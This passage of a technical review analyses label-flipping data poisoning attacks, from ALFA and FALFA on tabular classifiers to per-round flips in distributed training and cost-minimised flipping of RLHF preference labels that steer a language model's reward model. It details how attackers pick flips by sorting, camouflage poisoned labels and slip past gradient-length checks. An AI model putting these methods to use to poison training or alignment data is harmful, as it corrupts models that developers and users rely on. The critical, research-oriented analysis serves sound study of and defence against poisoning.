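The log-odds lost are the fall in the log-odds of the original labels, summed over the flipped examples. The victim's gain is the surrogate with its sign reversed, and the damage is the rise in training loss measured on the original labels, with any penalty included in both. In the nine-example model:

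| Labels flipped | Log-odds lost | Victim's gain | Damage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Two positive | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Two negative | 2.77 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 33% |

The gain and the damage are almost equal for the smallest attack because, in logistic regression, a flip adds a term to the training loss that is linear in the weights, which shifts the minimum without changing the curvature. For a small shift, the original loss rises by about as much as the loss on the flipped labels falls. This argument justifies the surrogate better than the assumption that training and test data share a distribution, but it applies only to small changes in a linear model. It does not carry over directly to the hinge loss, which has kinks, or to neural networks, whose scores are not linear in the weights.

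It also concerns the loss, while the attacker wants to cause errors. Counting errors on the original labels when choosing between several runs would fix this example, but replacing the surrogate with the loss on those labels would not. The example also defeats the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues.

A different gap arises when the victim is a network flexible enough to fit any set of labels with almost no loss. The surrogate is then minus the clean model's loss on the flipped labels, and it is minimised exactly by flipping the L labels the clean model is most confident about. A single sort finds these labels without any retraining. The flips are optimal for the surrogate even if they change no test predictions.

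Either kind of failure could explain why ALFA did less damage than its three rivals on the linearly separable data in the experiments of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues. Evaluating the surrogate on a rival's flips would help tell the two apart. A lower value than for ALFA's flips would mean the alternation had missed a better corner, while a higher value would mean the surrogate itself had misdirected the attack.

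"Optimal" therefore accurately describes the choice of labels in one round, with both models fixed. Chang and colleagues also call the final set of flips optimal, but like Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, they prove no bound on how far that set falls short of the best surrogate value, let alone the highest possible test error.

### What has been proved hard

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert support their claim that the problem is hard only with general results on bilevel and integer programmes. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues call choosing the worst flips for an SVM an NP-hard subset-selection problem, but give no proof. The hardness of a general class proves little about a particular problem in it. For example, choosing which labels to flip when both models are fixed is also an integer programme, but sorting solves it.

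*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants a chosen classification for one test point, like a loan applicant who wants approval. The attacker looks for the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the test point the chosen class. The paper shows that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete.

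The proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a label-flipping problem. A vertex cover in a network of points and lines is a set of points that touches every line. Each point becomes a negative training example with a single feature equal to 1, and no two points share that feature. Each line becomes a positive example that has the features of its two end points and one extra feature. The test example has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

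Suppose the classifier has no constant b. If the attacker flips neither end point of a line, both end points and the extra feature must have negative weights. The line's score is then a sum of three negative numbers, but its label is positive. So the attacker has to flip at least one end point of every line, or the line itself, which never saves a flip. Flipping a vertex cover is enough, so the fewest flips equal the size of the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

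The published proof sketch leaves out the constant term b, although the classifiers in the paper have one. A classifier that adds up the features and subtracts 2 gives −1 to every point, +1 to every line and −1 to the test point, so the attacker would need no flips. The original argument works again if we add as many positive examples with all features zero as there are points in the network. Then b cannot be negative unless the attacker flips all of these examples, which takes more flips than a smallest cover.

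The theorem leaves out several parts of ALFA's problem. Gupta and colleagues ask whether a suitable classifier exists, not whether the victim's training would find it. They consider one test point instead of the overall error, and they require the classifier to fit every training label. The reduction also needs more features as the network grows. With only two features, a straight line can label 300 points in at most 89,702 ways, so an attacker could check them all.

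*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also describes a problem as NP-hard in general: deciding whether any set of flips can make a victim training with a logistic loss learn a particular model chosen by the attacker. For example, in a logistic regression with one whole-number feature and no constant term, the flips must change the feature's total over the positive examples by an exact amount. Finding numbers that add up to an exact amount is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Neither this claim nor the theorem by Gupta and colleagues establishes that minimising the surrogate, or maximising the test error of a trained classifier, is NP-hard.

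### When sorting solves the real problem

For some classifiers, sorting gives the exact answer even with retraining. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, look for the fewest flips that change the prediction for one test point. They study an SVM without a constant, whose score is

α₁y'₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙy'ₙK(xₙ, x).

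Retraining normally changes the weights αᵢ. But if the cap on these weights is small enough, no training example can have a margin above 1 under any labels, and training sets every αᵢ to the cap. The score is then a weighted vote in which example i always has weight K(xᵢ, x). To change the prediction with the fewest flips, the attacker sorts the contributions that support it and flips the labels of the largest contributors first until the prediction changes.

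The same holds for kernel regression, which fits the labels with a squared loss, because its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels and the weights don't depend on the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that, with more than two classes, forcing the prediction to a particular class is NP-hard, but changing it without specifying the new class can be done in polynomial time.

The small cap restricts how closely the SVM can fit its data. For an SVM with an ordinary cap, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the bilevel problem exactly as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It replaces the victim's training with the conditions that every optimal SVM solution satisfies. These conditions contain products of unknowns, such as αᵢy'ᵢ. Because y'ᵢ can only be −1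 or +1, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable to equal the product, which is either −αᵢ or αᵢ. Extra 0/1 variables record whether each αᵢ is at zero, at the cap or in between.

Their method also applies to very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular kernel when trained on the hinge loss. Unlike ALFA's linear programme, it accounts for retraining without a surrogate or a relaxation. For 300 training examples with two classes, the method needs 900 binary variables and 90,000 variables for products of pairs, whereas ALFA's linear programme only requires sorting 300 numbers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the method is practical only for data sets of a few hundred training examples.

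## 2023: how fast and how damaging the cross-entropy attack proved

FALFA is not guaranteed to find the most harmful labels, so its value depends on how it performs in practice. Chang and colleagues tested it on ten tabular data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine-learning research. Where a data set had more than two classes, they merged or dropped classes until two were left. In Abalone, for example, the classifier had to tell shellfish with fewer than ten growth rings from the rest. The training sets had 455 to 1,600 examples and 4 to 40 features. Chang and colleagues kept a fifth of each data set for testing and ran every experiment five times.

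FALFA attacked the network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The baselines were random flips, ALFA and PoisSVM, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published in 2012. PoisSVM inserts new examples, with features adjusted to mislead an SVM, without changing the existing labels. For PoisSVM, a poisoning rate of 10% therefore means adding a tenth as many examples as the original training set contains.

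### A tie with ALFA

These are the losses in test accuracy, in percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The clean accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the classifiers in the experiment.

| Data set | Training examples | Clean test accuracy | Random flips | PoisSVM | ALFA | FALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,600 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Australian | 552 | 81.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
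| Banknote | 1,097 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| BreastCancer | 455 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| CMC | 1,178 | 77.5 | −0.2 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| HTRU2 | 1,600 | 92.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Phoneme | 1,600 | 85.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Ringnorm | 1,600 | 97.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Texture | 800 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Yeast | 713 | 65.8 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
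| Mean | | | 0.98 | 3.42 | 7.35 | 7.57 |

Random flips did little harm, and on two data sets accuracy rose slightly. PoisSVM lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on seven data sets, and almost half of the total accuracy loss it caused came from CMC. FALFA and ALFA both did more than seven times as much damage as random flips.

The results don't show that FALFA does more damage than ALFA, despite the phrase "superior attack potential" in the FALFA paper's abstract. FALFA did more damage on six data sets and ALFA on four. The widest gaps were on Yeast, where ALFA was 8.1 points ahead, and Phoneme, where FALFA was 4.8 points ahead. The average difference is 0.2 points in FALFA's favour, with a standard error of about 1.2.

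Chang and colleagues also call FALFA and ALFA tied, using paired t-tests on each data set at the 10% significance level. Each ranked first on seven data sets. They shared first place on five, FALFA held it alone on Phoneme and Ringnorm, and ALFA held it alone on Abalone and Yeast. PoisSVM ranked first on CMC. With only five runs per data set, a t-test can easily miss a real difference. A 3-point gap on Texture was not significant. On BreastCancer, FALFA's 1.9-point lead amounts to about two of the 114 test examples.

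Accuracy is a poor measure of damage on CMC. About 77% of its examples are positive, so a classifier that always predicts "positive" would be about as accurate as the clean models. An attack that made the victim model do this would barely lower its accuracy in the table.

The damage was also much milder than in the 2012 experiments, where ALFA reduced RBF classifiers to guessing on half of the data sets by flipping fewer than 10% of 200 labels. In 2023, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the victims' accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points on average. If the test set were as large as the training set, that would be roughly three extra test errors for every four flips. One likely reason for the milder damage is that Chang and colleagues tuned the SVM's settings by cross-validation, while Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used a fixed loss weight on every data set. The 2023 training sets were also larger.

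### Different attacks, different victims

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the attacks did not all target the same model. Chang and colleagues scored FALFA and random flips on the neural network, but for ALFA and PoisSVM they describe an SVM with an RBF kernel. A companion paper by Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), *Poison is Not Traceless*, prints the same results and confirms that PoisSVM attacked SVMs, which had lower accuracy to begin with. Neither paper states which model produced the ALFA scores, although the description of the set-up suggests the SVM.

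The table does not show that FALFA is the better attack, whether ALFA's victim was an SVM or the network. If it was an SVM, both the attacks and the victims differ, so we can't tell how much of any difference in the results comes from each. If Chang and colleagues instead trained the network on ALFA's labels, FALFA only tied with ALFA despite the advantage of choosing its flips for that network.

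In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of neural networks trained on labels flipped by ALFA fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 25%. The experiment used Moon, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents.

How much the choice of victim can matter is clear from Khan and Abusaqer (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They flipped labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They call this an attack, but they picked the examples uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label out of nine. It is therefore ordinary label noise, and it can't confirm or refute anything about optimised flips. The losses in test accuracy, in percentage points, were:

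| Victim | MNIST, 5% | MNIST, 10% | MNIST, 20% | Fashion, 5% | Fashion, 10% | Fashion, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear SVM | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With 10% of labels flipped on Fashion-MNIST, the linear SVM lost 6.6 points and the random forest 0.6. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, so the other trees can probably outvote any misled by a wrong label. The 6-point gap between the two classifiers is larger than the gap between FALFA and ALFA on nine of the ten tabular data sets.

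Small differences in this table mean little, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. The linear SVM lost more on Fashion-MNIST at 10% than at 20%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

### Labels that look easy to learn

Chang and colleagues also measured how well the poisoned model fits the labels it was trained on. As they raised the poisoning rate towards 40%, FALFA and ALFA lowered test accuracy, while accuracy on those labels stayed roughly level. Random flips lowered both accuracies. In the companion paper, training accuracy on artificial data fell by only 1.0 ± 5.6 points at a poisoning rate of 30%.

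They describe this as camouflaging "a highly skewed dataset as an easily solvable classification problem". By "skewed" they presumably mean that the flips have distorted the labels. They can't mean an uneven mix of classes, since nine of the ten data sets have between 44% and 63% positive examples.

Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 training labels right, and an attacker flips 10 labels at random. If its predictions stay the same, the classifier will match only about 86 of the new labels, so its training accuracy drops. If the attacker instead flips 10 labels in one corner of the feature space, they form a pattern that the classifier can learn. It then matches about 95 labels again, but it misclassifies new examples from that corner. If a tenth of the test examples lie there, test accuracy falls to about 85%.

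The first term of the surrogate objective, the tainted model's loss on the flipped labels, favours flips that the model can fit after retraining. If the clean model fits two sets of labels equally badly, the attacker prefers the set that the retrained model fits better. The attack therefore optimises partly for high training accuracy.

On Yeast, the hardest data set, training accuracy rose with the poisoning rate, while test accuracy changed little. Chang and colleagues suggest that once test accuracy is close to chance, the attack can no longer raise the test loss and lowers the training loss instead. But FALFA never measures the test loss, so it can't respond when that loss stops rising.

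FALFA's coefficients offer a more direct explanation. The value of a flip is the clean model's log-odds for the original label minus the tainted model's. Suppose retraining has brought the tainted model's log-odds to −1.5. If the clean model's were 4.6, the flip is worth 6.1, and most of that comes from the clean model. If they were 0.4, as they often are on a hard data set, the flip is worth 1.9, mostly because of the tainted model.

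On hard data, the attacker therefore mainly flips labels that disagree with the tainted model's predictions, in effect replacing some of the labels with those predictions. That makes the data easier to fit without necessarily making the classifier much worse. This would also help explain FALFA's small effect on Yeast, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ALFA has a similar surrogate and lowered its victim's performance there by 10.4 points.

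It is less clear how well the camouflage would deceive a careful user. Training accuracy often exceeds test accuracy without any attack, and on the clean Australian data the gap was already almost 10 points. Most practitioners would look at held-out examples instead. But if the attacker had flipped labels before the user split the data, the held-out set would contain flips too. Flips that follow a learnable pattern would then look correct there, and validation accuracy might stay high. Chang and colleagues didn't test this, since they kept the test labels clean. Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping is visible in standard metrics, but they also rely on a clean test set, which the victim may not have.

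### Why the timings say little about linear programming

The evidence for FALFA's speed comes from two data sets. On CMC, which Chang and colleagues call the worst case, FALFA took 22.4 ± 8.6 seconds, ALFA took 405.8 ± 348.4 seconds, or about 18 times as long, and PoisSVM took more than two hours. On BreastCancer, where the difference was smallest, FALFA took 5.3 ± 1.9 seconds and ALFA took 7.4 ± 5.6 seconds, or about 1.4 times as long. The speed-up claimed in the companion paper, "at least factor 20", is larger than either of these.

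Chang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the linear programme. They estimate that its running time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 2.5, or O(n^2.5). ALFA's 2012 version has twice as many variables as FALFA's, so each of its programmes should take about 5.7 times as long (2^2.5). FALFA also converged in 2 rounds on average, against more than 5 for ALFA. Together, these differences should make FALFA about 14 times as fast.

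In the same sentence, they call linear programming "an exponential-time algorithm", which contradicts their own formula. A running time of n^2.5 is polynomial. Doubling n always multiplies it by about 5.7, whereas an exponential running time such as 2ⁿ doubles with each added variable. Linear programming is also a type of problem, which several algorithms can solve. The simplex method is usually fast, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it can need exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear programme in polynomial time. Interior-point methods, which followed in the 1980s, also have a polynomial-time guarantee and are fast in practice.

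Even n^2.5 greatly overstates the time needed to solve FALFA's linear programme, because the attacker can solve it by sorting. Sorting 1,600 numbers takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer, and sorting twice as many takes only a little more than twice as long.

The timings don't follow the formula either. CMC has 2.6 times as many training examples as BreastCancer, so a running time proportional to n^2.5 would be about 11 times as long. FALFA took 4 times as long and ALFA took 55 times as long. Four of the data sets were larger than CMC, and ALFA's time on CMC varied enormously between runs even though the linear programme was the same size every time. The number of rounds and the SVM training time are therefore more likely than the size of the linear programme to explain ALFA's slowness on CMC. SVM training can be slow when the classes overlap heavily, as they seem to in CMC.

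Training probably accounts for most of FALFA's time too. With mini-batches of 128 examples, one pass through the CMC training set takes 10 gradient steps, so the maximum of 400 passes takes 4,000. Training the clean model and then retraining twice takes up to 12,000 steps. At just under 2 milliseconds per step, which is ordinary for a small network, 12,000 steps would take the full 22.4 seconds. On BreastCancer, the same calculation gives up to 4,800 steps at about 1.1 milliseconds each.

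The experiment therefore mostly compares the time needed to train a network a few times with the time needed to train an SVM more often. The software also differed. According to the companion paper, the baseline attacks came from two general-purpose libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and SecML. To isolate the effect of the linear programme, one would have to run both versions on the same victim model and time the retraining separately.

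An attacker might not need to retrain a tabular foundation model, because it takes the labelled rows as input when it makes a prediction. The attacker would only have to run the model again after each change of labels. However, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses label flipping only as a simple baseline, relabelling a share of the malicious rows as benign.

### What two rounds imply

FALFA is fast because it needs few rounds, but this also raises doubts about what the loop contributes. If the loop stops when the labels no longer change, convergence after two rounds means the second linear programme returned the same flips as the first. The attacker would then have found the final labels after retraining only once, on randomly flipped labels.

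A flexible network can easily cause this. Once it has learned the first round's flips, the log-odds of the original labels have fallen sharply for those examples, so they have the most negative coefficients in the next round. The linear programme then keeps the same flips, and the loop ends. If the network had learned the initial random flips equally well, the attack would have ended with random noise. FALFA did far more damage than random noise, so this probably didn't happen often.

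FALFA therefore seems to make few of the later corrections that can distinguish ALFA from furthest-first flipping. Chang and colleagues didn't use furthest-first flipping as a baseline, although it needs no retraining and might do as much damage as FALFA.

### No independent check

The companion paper by Chang, Dost and colleagues uses FALFA to generate training data for a poisoning detector, but it doesn't replicate the experiment. Its timings, including the variation between runs, match those in the FALFA paper to the last decimal. One paper lists an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and the other an RTX 3090 with older software, so at least one description of the setup must be wrong for these timings.

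The bibliographic database dblp lists the FALFA paper by Chang and colleagues only as a preprint. By late 2026, the paper seemed to have no peer-reviewed version and no replication by another group.

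## 2025–2026: flips chosen during training, and the fewest flips that yield a given model

With ALFA and FALFA, the attacker chooses all the flips before the victim trains, and has to retrain the model to see their effect. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, an attacker can predict how a flip changes the gradient (the vector of slopes that training uses to adjust the weights) without retraining. Researchers have since used this fact to choose new flips in every round of training, if the attacker has access to the training process, and to calculate the fewest flips that would produce a particular model.

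### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

Take logistic regression, and treat the constant b as one more weight whose feature is always 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on example i is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Flipping the label from 1 to 0 adds xᵢ to this gradient, and flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts xᵢ. The change doesn't depend on the weights, because the probability pᵢ, the only part of the gradient that does, cancels. The six-link e-mail from a stranger has the features 6 (links), 0 (known sender) and 1 (the constant). Changing its label from "spam" to "not spam" adds (6, 0, 1) to the gradient at any point in training.

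Under cross-entropy, flipping a label from 1 to 0 raises the loss by the score s. In a linear model s is w·x, so the flip shifts the gradient with respect to the weights by x, whatever the current weights are. With the hinge loss, a flip shifts the gradient by twice the features if the score lies between −1 and 1, and by the features once otherwise, so the attacker has to know the current weights. In a neural network trained with cross-entropy, the shift is the gradient of the score, which changes as the hidden layers change.

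Flipping two labels changes the gradient at any fixed weights by the sum of the changes each flip makes alone, but the flips' effects on the fully trained model do not add in this way.

### New flips in every round

In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, Abdessamad El-Kabid and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi study distributed training, in which many workers contribute examples and a server averages the resulting gradients to update the model. One worker is malicious. In each round, it receives a new random share of the clean data, reads the model's current weights, flips some labels and passes the examples on. The flips last only for that round.

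The attacker has write access to a fraction k of the data and may flip at most a fraction b of those labels, so at most a fraction kb of all labels is flipped in any round.

Let Δ be the step the server would take on the clean labels, the negative of the clean gradient. The attacker chooses flips that minimise the dot product of Δ and the real step, so that the real step points as far against Δ as possible. For a small step, the loss on the clean labels falls in proportion to this product, so no other choice of flips would leave that loss higher after the step.

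A softmax classifier with several classes has one weight vector for each class. If example n has the label c, it moves the weights of class c by (1 − p_c)xₙ and those of every other class j by −pⱼxₙ. Changing its label from y to c therefore subtracts xₙ from the step for class y and adds it to the step for class c. The probabilities cancel again, so the attacker only needs one number per class,

q(n, c) = Δ_c · xₙ,

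where Δ_c is the part of the clean step that applies to the weights of class c. This number says how much the clean step would raise the example's score for that class. The best new label is the class with the lowest value, and the gain from the flip is

Γₙ = q(n, y) − (the lowest q(n, c) over all classes).

The attacker sorts the examples by gain and flips those with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. With two classes, the same sort solves FALFA's linear programme, but this attack uses the reversed clean step where FALFA uses w' − w.

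Suppose there are three classes, and Δ gives the following numbers for three examples.

| Example | Label | q for A | q for B | q for C | Best new label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | C | 1.0 |
| 2 | C | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | B | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | none | 0 |

With a budget of one flip, the attacker relabels example 1 as C. The 2025 version of the paper instead ranked examples by their lowest q, which would have led the attacker to relabel example 2 as B, for less than a third of the gain. Its proof that this rule was optimal fails because it relies on an inequality about rearranging a fixed set of labels, and flipping labels changes the set. The revised version correctly ranks examples by Γₙ. Each flip lowers the dot product by its own gain regardless of the other flips, so the flips with the largest gains form the best set.

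### Optimal in each round, not over the whole run

The theorem covers one round and requires the server to take the mean of the gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi say they do not prove the attack optimal over a whole training run.

An attacker who makes the best choice in every round can still do badly. This happens in the earlier example of logistic regression without features, trained on six positive and three negative examples, if the attacker flips two labels in every round. The clean step changes b in proportion to 6 − 9p. If training starts at p = 0.5, this is positive, so the attacker flips two positive labels to oppose it. The step becomes proportional to 4 − 9p, p settles at 4/9, and the error rate is 67%. If training starts at p = 0.75, the clean step would lower b, so the attacker flips two negative labels to raise it. Now p settles at 8/9, above the clean solution of 2/3, but the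 model still predicts positive for every example and the error rate stays at 33%.

### How much damage the changing flips do

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained logistic regression on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On each dataset they ran a ten-class task and a two-class task (zeros against ones for MNIST, airplanes against automobiles for CIFAR-10). Training took 200 passes through the data, and the attacker chose new flips in each pass. They averaged the results over six runs.

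In the two-class tasks, flipping 0.1% of the labels in each pass lowered test accuracy by around 6%. With up to 25% flipped, the attacker could keep the model at the level of random guessing. With ten classes, flipping up to 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10–19%.

These budgets are not comparable with those of ALFA and FALFA. If the attacker flips a new random 0.1% of the labels in each of 200 passes, about 18% of the examples will have had a wrong label at least once. The attacker also sees the current weights, which an attacker who flips labels only once, before training, cannot do.

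Unstable training may also have contributed to the 6% loss. The 2025 version kept the pixels on their original scale, which for MNIST is 0 to 255, so the squared length of a typical digit is several million. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, one confidently misclassified example can shift its own log-odds by tens of units in a single step. Steps this large make the model easy to disturb, however the flipped labels are chosen. The revised version notes that examples with large features can dominate the ranking in unnormalised data, which can narrow the gap between optimised and random flips.

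The 2025 version also claims to be the first to show that an attacker can make a model useless by flipping labels alone, under a strict budget. This claim does not account for ALFA's 2012 results against RBF classifiers.

For the same total number of flips, the attacker did more damage with write access to many labels and permission to flip few of them than with write access to few labels and permission to flip them all. When k was small, b made no difference to test accuracy. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi explain that a larger pool gives the attacker more gradients to choose from.

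The sorting rule shows why a larger pool of labels helps the attacker. If the gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who can reach only 100 labels and flips them all gets an average gain of 0.5, while one who flips the best 100 out of 1,000 gets about 0.95. In a single round, enlarging the pool never hurts the attacker, since the old flips are still available. For someone who manages annotators, this suggests that the share of the data one person has access to matters, as well as the number of labels that person gets wrong.

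The attacker can also steer the model towards chosen weights by replacing Δ with the direction from those weights back to the current ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used a model trained on swapped classes as the target. The targeted and untargeted attacks did similar harm when write access was below about 20%, and the untargeted attack did more above that. They call the difference, on the order of 0.2, too small to matter much in practice, but it is 20 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

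Many servers that expect malicious workers replace the plain mean with another method. For each weight, the server can take the median of the submitted values, or discard the largest and smallest 10% and average the rest. The optimality proof fails for both methods because it requires each flip to contribute separately to the total. In the revised version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that the same selection rule still worked in tests against both methods and against a small neural network.

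They also found that the attacker's gradients were about as long as those of honest workers, between 0.04% and 2.8% longer on average with normalised data. A server that checks only for unusually long gradients would miss the attack. The similarity in length probably depends on how well the model fits, though. The gradient on one example has length |p − y| times the length of its features, so flipping the label of an example that the model gets right with 90% confidence makes its gradient nine times as long.

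### The fewest flips for a given reward model

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study how much harm a fixed number of flips can do. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, by Shigeki Kusaka, Keita Saito and colleagues, instead minimizes the number of flips needed to achieve a given outcome.

The victim is a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt and learns from preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains such a model first and then tunes a language model to give answers that score highly. Kusaka and colleagues start with a reward model that computes d fixed features for a prompt and an answer, and multiplies them by trainable weights r. Let uᵢ be the features of the first answer in comparison i minus those of the second. The model's probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is

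pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−r·uᵢ)).

This is a logistic regression without a constant, with uᵢ as the features. Let θᵢ be the label: 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer, 0 if the second, and a fraction if several annotators disagreed. Put the vectors uᵢ side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ, so that Φθ is the sum θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ. The total cross-entropy loss splits as Patrini and colleagues described, with the labels only in the last term:

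log(1 + exp(r·u₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(r·uₙ)) − r·Φθ.

Two sets of labels with the same Φθ therefore give the same loss for every r. At the best r, the gradient is zero, so Φp = Φθ. Kusaka and colleagues prove that this condition uniquely determines the reward differences between answers if the feature differences in the data span all those that can occur.

Now suppose the attacker already has some labels θ' that produce the reward model they want, perhaps from an existing attack. They can look for a cheaper change ζ to the original labels θ that has the same effect:

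minimise |ζ₁| + … + |ζₙ|,

with Φζ = Φ(θ' − θ) and every θᵢ + ζᵢ between 0 and 1.

Kusaka and colleagues remove the absolute values by writing ζ = ζ⁺ − ζ⁻, where both parts are zero or positive, and minimising the sum of all their entries. This gives a linear programme with two variables per comparison. At an optimum, no label has both parts above zero, because reducing both by the same amount would lower the sum without changing ζ.

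If every original label is 0 or 1, half of those variables are unnecessary. Each label can only move in one direction, so FALFA's multiplier λᵢ removes the absolute value here too, and the programme becomes

minimise z₁ + … + zₙ, with λ₁z₁u₁ + … + λₙzₙuₙ = Φ(θ' − θ) and every zᵢ between 0 and 1.

The flip count is now in the objective instead of the constraints. The constraints are now d equations that link the labels, so sorting no longer solves the programme.

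An attack can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer flips. Suppose there is a single feature, and an attack flips ten comparisons from 1 to 0, each with a feature difference of 0.5. This lowers Φθ by 5. If the data also contain one comparison labelled 1 with a feature difference of 5, flipping that one label instead produces the same reward model.

In this example, the finished reward model is identical in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the model alone which labels an annotator falsified and has to check the labels.

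### Bounds on the cheapest attack

Let v be the label change with the smallest sum of squares that satisfies Φv = Φ(θ' − θ), ignoring the requirement that labels stay between 0 and 1. It is the projection of θ' − θ onto the space spanned by the rows of Φ. Kusaka and colleagues show that the cheapest attack costs at least

(v₁² + … + vₙ²) / (the largest |vᵢ|).

They derive this bound from the dual of the optimisation problem, but it can be proved more directly. Any permitted ζ is v plus a vector perpendicular to v, so ζ₁v₁ + … + ζₙvₙ equals the sum of the squared entries of v. This sum is at most the total cost of ζ times the largest |vᵢ|, and dividing by the largest |vᵢ| gives the bound. In the one-feature example, if the data contain only those 11 comparisons, the entries of v are −0.09 for each of the ten small comparisons and −0.91 for the large one. The bound is then exactly one flip,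 which the attacker can achieve.

Since v may push some labels below 0 or above 1, Kusaka and colleagues mix it with the original attack θ' − θ until every label is in range. Let α* be the distance by which θ + v falls outside the range, and ᾱ the distance by which θ' lies inside it. The mixture gives the original attack a weight of α*/(α* + ᾱ). The cost of the mixture and the cost of the original attack are both upper bounds on the minimum cost.

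The mixture helps only if the target labels are all strictly between 0 and 1. If even one label in θ' is exactly 0 or 1, then ᾱ is zero. Whenever v falls outside the range, the mixture is just the original attack, and the theorem shows only that the smallest attack is no larger than the one the attacker already has. In experiments with artificial data, the total size of v was nevertheless a good upper estimate whenever it was below the size of the original attack, and it was roughly three to four times the lower bound.

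### Why many comparisons and few features help the attacker

The attacker has n labels to adjust and d equations to satisfy. If n is much larger than d, the attacker can change the labels in many ways without changing the model, and some of these changes undo flips that the original attack did not need.

For a rough estimate, suppose the feature differences point evenly in all directions and the original attack flips F labels at random. The projection keeps about a fraction d/n of the change, so the squares of v's entries sum to about Fd/n, and their absolute values sum to at most about √(Fd). With d = 100 features and n = 1,000 comparisons, 100 random flips give a bound of √(100 × 100) = 100, which is no reduction. With 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 random flips give √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, a tenth of the original number.

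Random flips are an easy case, however, because their effects on the features mostly cancel, leaving little for an attack with fewer flips to reproduce. A deliberate attack pushes the features in a consistent direction, so fewer of its flips are unnecessary. Kusaka and colleagues found this with RLHFPoison, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues that normally teaches language models to write longer answers. On artificial data, the reduction in flips grew more slowly for RLHFPoison than for random flips, though in both cases it began at about five comparisons per feature.

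If one set of features can express everything another can, attacks on the richer set never need fewer flips to reach the same target rewards. Kusaka and colleagues take this as a sign that more features make a model more robust to flipped labels. The comparison assumes fixed features, but developers often train the features too.

For trainable features, Kusaka and colleagues consider the worst case for the victim, in which the features adapt until only the target reward matters. This reduces the d equations to one, so sorting again solves the linear programme. The attacker flips the comparisons that move the target reward furthest in the desired direction, including a fraction of the last one. The resulting number of flips is a lower bound on what the attacker needs, but they warn that it is probably too pessimistic, because real training may not find such features even where they exist.

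### From label probabilities back to labels

The linear programme's solution may include fractional labels, such as 0.3. Kusaka and colleagues allow for this in their theory by letting the attacker set the probability of each label and assuming that the victim minimises the expected loss over those probabilities. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the attacker knows the reward model's structure.

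With ten annotators per comparison, a label of 0.3 means that three prefer the first answer. With one annotator, the label must be rounded to 0 or 1, so Φθ no longer matches exactly. In the artificial experiments, this rounding changed the reward model's predicted preferences by only about 10% of the original attack's effect, provided there were enough comparisons.

The geometry of linear programmes helps to explain this. At a vertex, at least n constraints hold with equality, and at most d of them are the programme's equations. The rest fix labels at 0 or 1, so at most d labels are fractional. With 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, a solver that returns a vertex leaves at most 0.1% of the labels to round.

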